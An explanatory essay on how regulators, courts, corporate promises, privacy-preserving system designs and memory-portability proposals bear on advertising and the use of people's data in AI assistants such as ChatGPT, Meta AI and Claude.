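When Meta finally asked Europeans for consent, they could either accept personalised advertising or pay €9.99 a month (more on a phone) for Facebook and Instagram without advertisements. Critics call this "pay or consent".

The Commission objected under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law for the largest platforms. The Act requires Meta to get consent before it combines a person's data from different services, and to offer people who refuse an equivalent service that uses less of their data. The Commission decided that a paid subscription was not equivalent to a free service, and in April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million, about ten hours of the company's revenue that year.

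Meta appealed to the EU's General Court. It has a reasonable argument, because the Court of Justice had mentioned "an appropriate fee" as a possible alternative to consent, and many European newspapers make readers the same offer. But Meta had already cut the price and added a free version with less personalised advertisements in November 2024. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would present this choice more clearly from January 2026, and that the Commission would monitor how many people took it up.

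The dispute changed what Meta could do with data from people who refused, but Meta could still show them advertisements. European law has also made Meta and OpenAI more cautious about using Europeans' AI chats to choose advertisements.

### American regulators and courts

The United States has no general privacy law, but the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Its most powerful remedy is to order a company to delete models built with improperly obtained data. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled users about face recognition, to delete the models it had built with their photos. The prospect of losing a model gives a company a stronger reason to obtain data properly than the prospect of a fine.

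In 2024 the FTC warned companies against quietly rewriting their privacy terms to train AI on people's data. A company can avoid that problem by announcing the change, as Anthropic did with a pop-up in 2025. The agency also limited the trade in records in January 2025, when its final order against the data broker Mobilewalla barred the company from collecting data in advertising auctions for any purpose except bidding.

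About twenty states let people opt out of targeted advertising and of the sale of their data. California also runs a website where residents can tell every registered data broker to delete their records. Brokers had to begin acting on these requests in August 2026. The website does not cover what people tell ChatGPT or Meta AI, because OpenAI and Meta collect it directly from users.

State attorneys general and private plaintiffs have brought the largest American claims. Several involve Meta and are easy to confuse. The table's figures for the child-safety case come from Fortune (2026), and those for the Flo app case come from *Meta's litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion* (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026). *Meta to pay $25B in New Mexico case over misleading Facebook users* (Stan, 2026) covers the settlement with most of the states.

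| Case against Meta | Complaint | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Recognising faces in photos without permission | Settled for $1.4 billion in July 2024 |
| Users of Flo | Collecting health data through code in another company's app | Jury found against Meta in August 2025; damages, possibly $6 billion, still open a year later |
| New Mexico, child safety | Harming children and hiding what it knew | $942 million in total by August 2026 |
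| Most US states | Harm to young users | Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay roughly $18 billion |
| New Mexico, user data | Misleading statements about privacy and other policies | $25 billion penalty on 21 October 2026; Meta plans to appeal |

The $25 billion penalty was for Facebook's public statements, and the case was not about AI. New Mexico sued in 2021, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A jury found 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders misleading, according to *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026). The statements were about who had access to users' data, how Facebook handled hate speech and misinformation, and other internal policies.

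The jury multiplied the number of those statements by the number of people in the state who might have seen them, and counted more than 43 million violations, or about 1.7 million per statement in a state of 2.1 million people. At the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have been $219 billion. Judge Francis Mathew cut it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The state had asked for at least $35 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion.

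The number of violations is the weakest part of the judgment. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Knauth and Novak Jones that an appeal court might not accept violations without proof that a particular person saw a statement or relied on it. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University asked how many times the same company could deceive one person. But New Mexico law allows a penalty for each wilful violation, so the size of the total will not necessarily lead a court to overturn the judgment.

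Judge Mathew connected the statements to Facebook's business, writing that the wrongdoing related to how Facebook "induces people onto the platform and ultimately keeps them there" (quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Fined $25B Over Privacy, Content Moderation*, 2026). But a company can avoid this kind of penalty by describing its practices accurately, without collecting less data. If the full penalty survives appeal, it will cost Meta about five weeks of revenue at its current rate, roughly the same share of annual revenue as the FTC's $5 billion fine in 2019.

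The Flo verdict involved a smaller sum but is more relevant to AI. Flo is a period-tracking app, and Meta's code inside it sent Meta information about what users entered. The jury applied a California law against eavesdropping, so the offence was the collection itself. Chatbots that pass chat titles or prompts to trackers work in a similar way.

### Promises about advertising

In February 2026, the month OpenAI began testing advertisements, Anthropic promised to keep them out of Claude. It left itself room to change course, saying in the same statement that it would be open about its reasons if it ever had to revisit the decision.

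OpenAI's pledges also have gaps. Its January statement, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), ruled out selling conversations to advertisers but not using them to choose advertisements. OpenAI also said it would always offer a plan without advertisements, but according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, it left open whether other paid plans would carry them. The pledge does not set a price for the ad-free plan.

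WhatsApp made a stronger promise, and its founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, clearly meant it. Both had worked at Yahoo and disliked advertising. In 2012 they explained on the company's blog why they would not sell advertisements, and when Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, Koum told users that nothing would change. In 2016 WhatsApp began sharing users' phone numbers with Facebook to improve its advertisements. Acton left in 2017 and Koum in 2018. In June 2025 WhatsApp announced advertisements of its own, in a tab separate from people's messages.

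In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving it misleading information during its review of the WhatsApp merger. Facebook had said that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts. The Commission left the merger in place, and the fine was less than 1 percent of what Facebook had paid for WhatsApp.

Google changed its position more openly. For years it promised to keep DoubleClick's browsing records separate from the names in Google accounts unless users opted in. In 2016 it removed that promise from its privacy policy and asked existing users to accept a new setting. Laws against deception don't prevent such a change, because a company that announces a new policy hasn't lied about the old one.

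A company's promise binds it when someone else can enforce it. Facebook's 2012 settlement with the FTC made its privacy assurances legally binding, so the agency could fine it $5 billion in 2019. An AI company could similarly commit in its contracts never to use existing chats for advertising, even if its policy for new chats changed. It could also give an outside body a veto. Anthropic has done this in part by letting a trust with no financial stake in the company choose most of the company's directors. The trust could replace directors who wanted advertisements, but it is not required to.

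Customers can enforce a company's promise by leaving. Anthropic's business customers could take large contracts to a competitor, so the company currently has a financial reason to keep its promise. WhatsApp's users had much less of this power, because they would have had to persuade their friends to leave with them.

### Systems that keep data from their operators

WhatsApp still encrypts messages, though it has abandoned its promise not to carry advertising. Since 2016, only the people in a conversation have been able to read its messages by default, so a new owner or manager cannot simply start scanning old ones for advertisers. Questions to an AI model are harder to protect this way because the model has to read them to answer.

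A company can run a small model on the user's phone, so the user's question never leaves the device. For larger models, Apple built Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024. An iPhone encrypts the request so that only an approved server can open it, and only uses servers whose software appears in a public log. Researchers can inspect that software. Apple says the server deletes the request after answering and that Apple staff cannot read it. Another company relays the request, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.

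Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, encrypts saved chats with a key only the user holds. Its servers still have to read each new question to answer it, and at that point users rely on Proton's promise to keep no logs. People can also download a model and run it on their own computer.

| Design | Who else can read a question | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Model on a phone | Nobody | Web searches and anything the assistant sends to other apps |
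| Sealed cloud, such as Apple's | Nobody, if the hardware and software work as described | The time and size of a request, and anything passed to outside services |
| Encrypted storage, such as Lumo's | The provider's servers, while they answer | Account details and the times of use |
| Model on the user's own computer | Nobody | Web searches, and whatever the surrounding software reports to its maker |

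Sealed clouds depend on chips that keep a computer's owner from seeing the data it is processing. In October 2025 researchers showed they could extract secret keys from such chips made by Intel and AMD, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which most criminals lack but the company running the data centre has.

Each design also protects only the steps it covers. *Can Meta be trusted with user data to power its AI agents?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports Meta's claim that even Meta cannot access what people give its Muse agents. These agents can make purchases, analyse bank records and look into health information. Suppose Ana's agent buys her running shoes. Meta may be unable to read their conversation, but the shop can still report the purchase to Meta, as shops already do. Hutchinson lists Meta's past misuse of data and doubts that the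 public will trust the company. This lack of trust would matter less if outsiders could check the system.

Private systems can still show advertisements. The Brave browser downloads a catalogue of advertisements and chooses which ones to show on the user's device. An assistant could do the same, and the advertiser would learn about Ana's interest only if she clicked. But the assistant's maker would lose most of what it learns about which advertisements work, so advertising companies have little reason to build such a system unless users or regulators demand it.

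### Taking chats and memory elsewhere

People who could easily move to another assistant would not have to accept worse terms. Tim O'Reilly, whose explanation of Silicon Valley's decline depends on customers being unable to leave, proposes easier switching as his main remedy, through openness, portability and interoperability. The details are in *Protocols and Power*, a policy brief by Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025).

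Moure and colleagues argue that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so companies will compete through what they know about each user, and every conversation adds to the leader's advantage. They propose three remedies:

- Large platforms should let an authorised assistant read a user's data and act for her, free of charge.
- AI companies should make memory portable, including what they have inferred about her.
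- Companies should keep intimate conversations away from commercial targeting, let users erase what an assistant has learned, and switch to a private mode for sensitive questions.

Article 20 of the GDPR already gives Europeans a right to take their data with them. It covers what a person provided and what a service observed her doing, but usually not what the service inferred. If Ana wrote that her knee hurt, she can take that message, but she may not be able to take the assistant's conclusion that she worries about injury, which could be more useful.

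Moure and colleagues cite banking as a precedent. European banks must give licensed companies free access to a customer's account data if the customer agrees. But bank records are much more uniform than memories, and a licensed payment company knows roughly what it may do with a list of transactions.

Some of the software exists. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic, lets any assistant request data from outside services in a common format. O'Reilly's AI Disclosures Project has built a prototype that gathers the histories of more than twelve coding agents into one searchable index. The project sought $30,000 on Manifund, a site for charitable grants, to turn the prototype into a dependable tool and a draft standard. The prototype only reads histories. Letting agents write to a shared memory would raise the question of who may change what, and with whose consent. The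 project also admits in its request that companies with enough locked-in users may refuse to take part. Its *Missing Mechanisms for the Human+AI Economy* now lists an Open Memory Protocol Initiative as launched.

*Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026) argues that people can neither move an assistant's memory nor prove that a company has deleted it. People can move a memory by copying and pasting it, but proving deletion is harder. The scope of W3C's AI Agent Memory Interoperability Community Group includes encrypting memories and erasing them by destroying the key. This would make the stored copy unreadable, but would not affect a copy that a company had already decrypted and kept.

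Portability can spread data more widely. If Ana moves her data to a new assistant and forgets to delete her old account, both companies have her medical history. The assistant's saved memory may also contain notes about her sister, who never agreed to let either company have them. Facebook users exposed their friends in the same way when they installed the quiz app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Facebook then restricted what data apps could take, which protected users and kept useful data from its competitors.

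Moure and colleagues recognise these risks, and their third proposal responds to them. In August 2025 they wrote that a separation between intimate conversations and commercial targeting already appeared to be emerging, but within six months OpenAI had begun choosing advertisements based on people's chats. OpenAI excludes subjects such as health, though it set that limit itself. A right to move data needs an enforceable limit on what the recipient can do with it. Open banking has one because regulators license the recipients.

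Competition also protects privacy only if people choose services for their privacy. A new, free assistant that made importing data easy and was funded by more intrusive advertisements might do very well.

### The case for advertising

Many people would get a worse assistant, or none, if companies could make money only from subscriptions. A $20-a-month subscription is a modest expense for an American professional but a large one for a student in Nigeria. By October 2026, advertising helped pay for ChatGPT in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. When Anthropic mocked chatbot advertisements in its television commercials in February, Sam Altman replied that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people.

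Very small payments cannot easily replace advertising. WhatsApp used to charge 99 cents a year after a free first year, which is about what ChatGPT's advertising was earning per weekly user in August 2026. WhatsApp dropped the fee in 2016, saying that many of its users had no bank card.

People also value free services highly. In a 2019 study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the typical American user wanted $48 to give up Facebook for a month. Brynjolfsson and another team, which included Meta employees, later studied an experiment in which Facebook showed some users no ads for years. Those users wanted about as much money to leave Facebook as users who saw ads. The result suggests that ads annoy people less than critics assume, though it provides little evidence about tracking, which users can't see.

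In March 2026, OpenAI similarly reported that its test of advertisements in ChatGPT had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements. These results come from the company's own measures and cover only the first weeks of the test. Search Engine Land notes that Altman had earlier warned that advertisements could erode trust.

Whether people let companies use their data depends heavily on how easy and how expensive it is to refuse. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, 81 percent of Americans were concerned about how companies use their data, yet 56 percent said they often agreed to privacy policies without reading them. Almost everyone accepts when refusing costs money. The privacy group noyb cites a consent rate of 99.9 percent from a company that runs "pay or consent" systems for websites, where refusing costs €1.99 a month. But most people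 refuse when it is free and takes one tap, as with Apple's prompt.

In 2013, Alessandro Acquisti and two colleagues found that shoppers offered the same choice between $2 and privacy decided differently depending on which option they started with. Some shoppers received a $10 gift card that nobody would track and could exchange it for a $12 card that recorded their purchases. About half kept the private card. Others started with the $12 card and could exchange it for the private one, but only about a tenth did. Defenders of advertising are right that users often accept tracking in return for a benefit, but this is weak evidence that they prefer it.

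ChatGPT's option to refuse advertisements falls between these cases, because it costs no money but reduces what users can do. TechRadar's *ChatGPT will let you ditch ads for free* questions whether it is worth it. If many users agreed, that would show they could tolerate advertisements, but not whether they wanted the company to use their old conversations.

The need to fund free access is a stronger argument for advertising than for keeping records of users' chats. A company can choose to show an advertisement for running shoes based only on the question a user has just asked. OpenAI already shows advertisements chosen this way to people who refuse personalisation. Comparing its revenue from these advertisements with its revenue from personalised ones would show how much free access depends on past chats, but OpenAI has not published that comparison.
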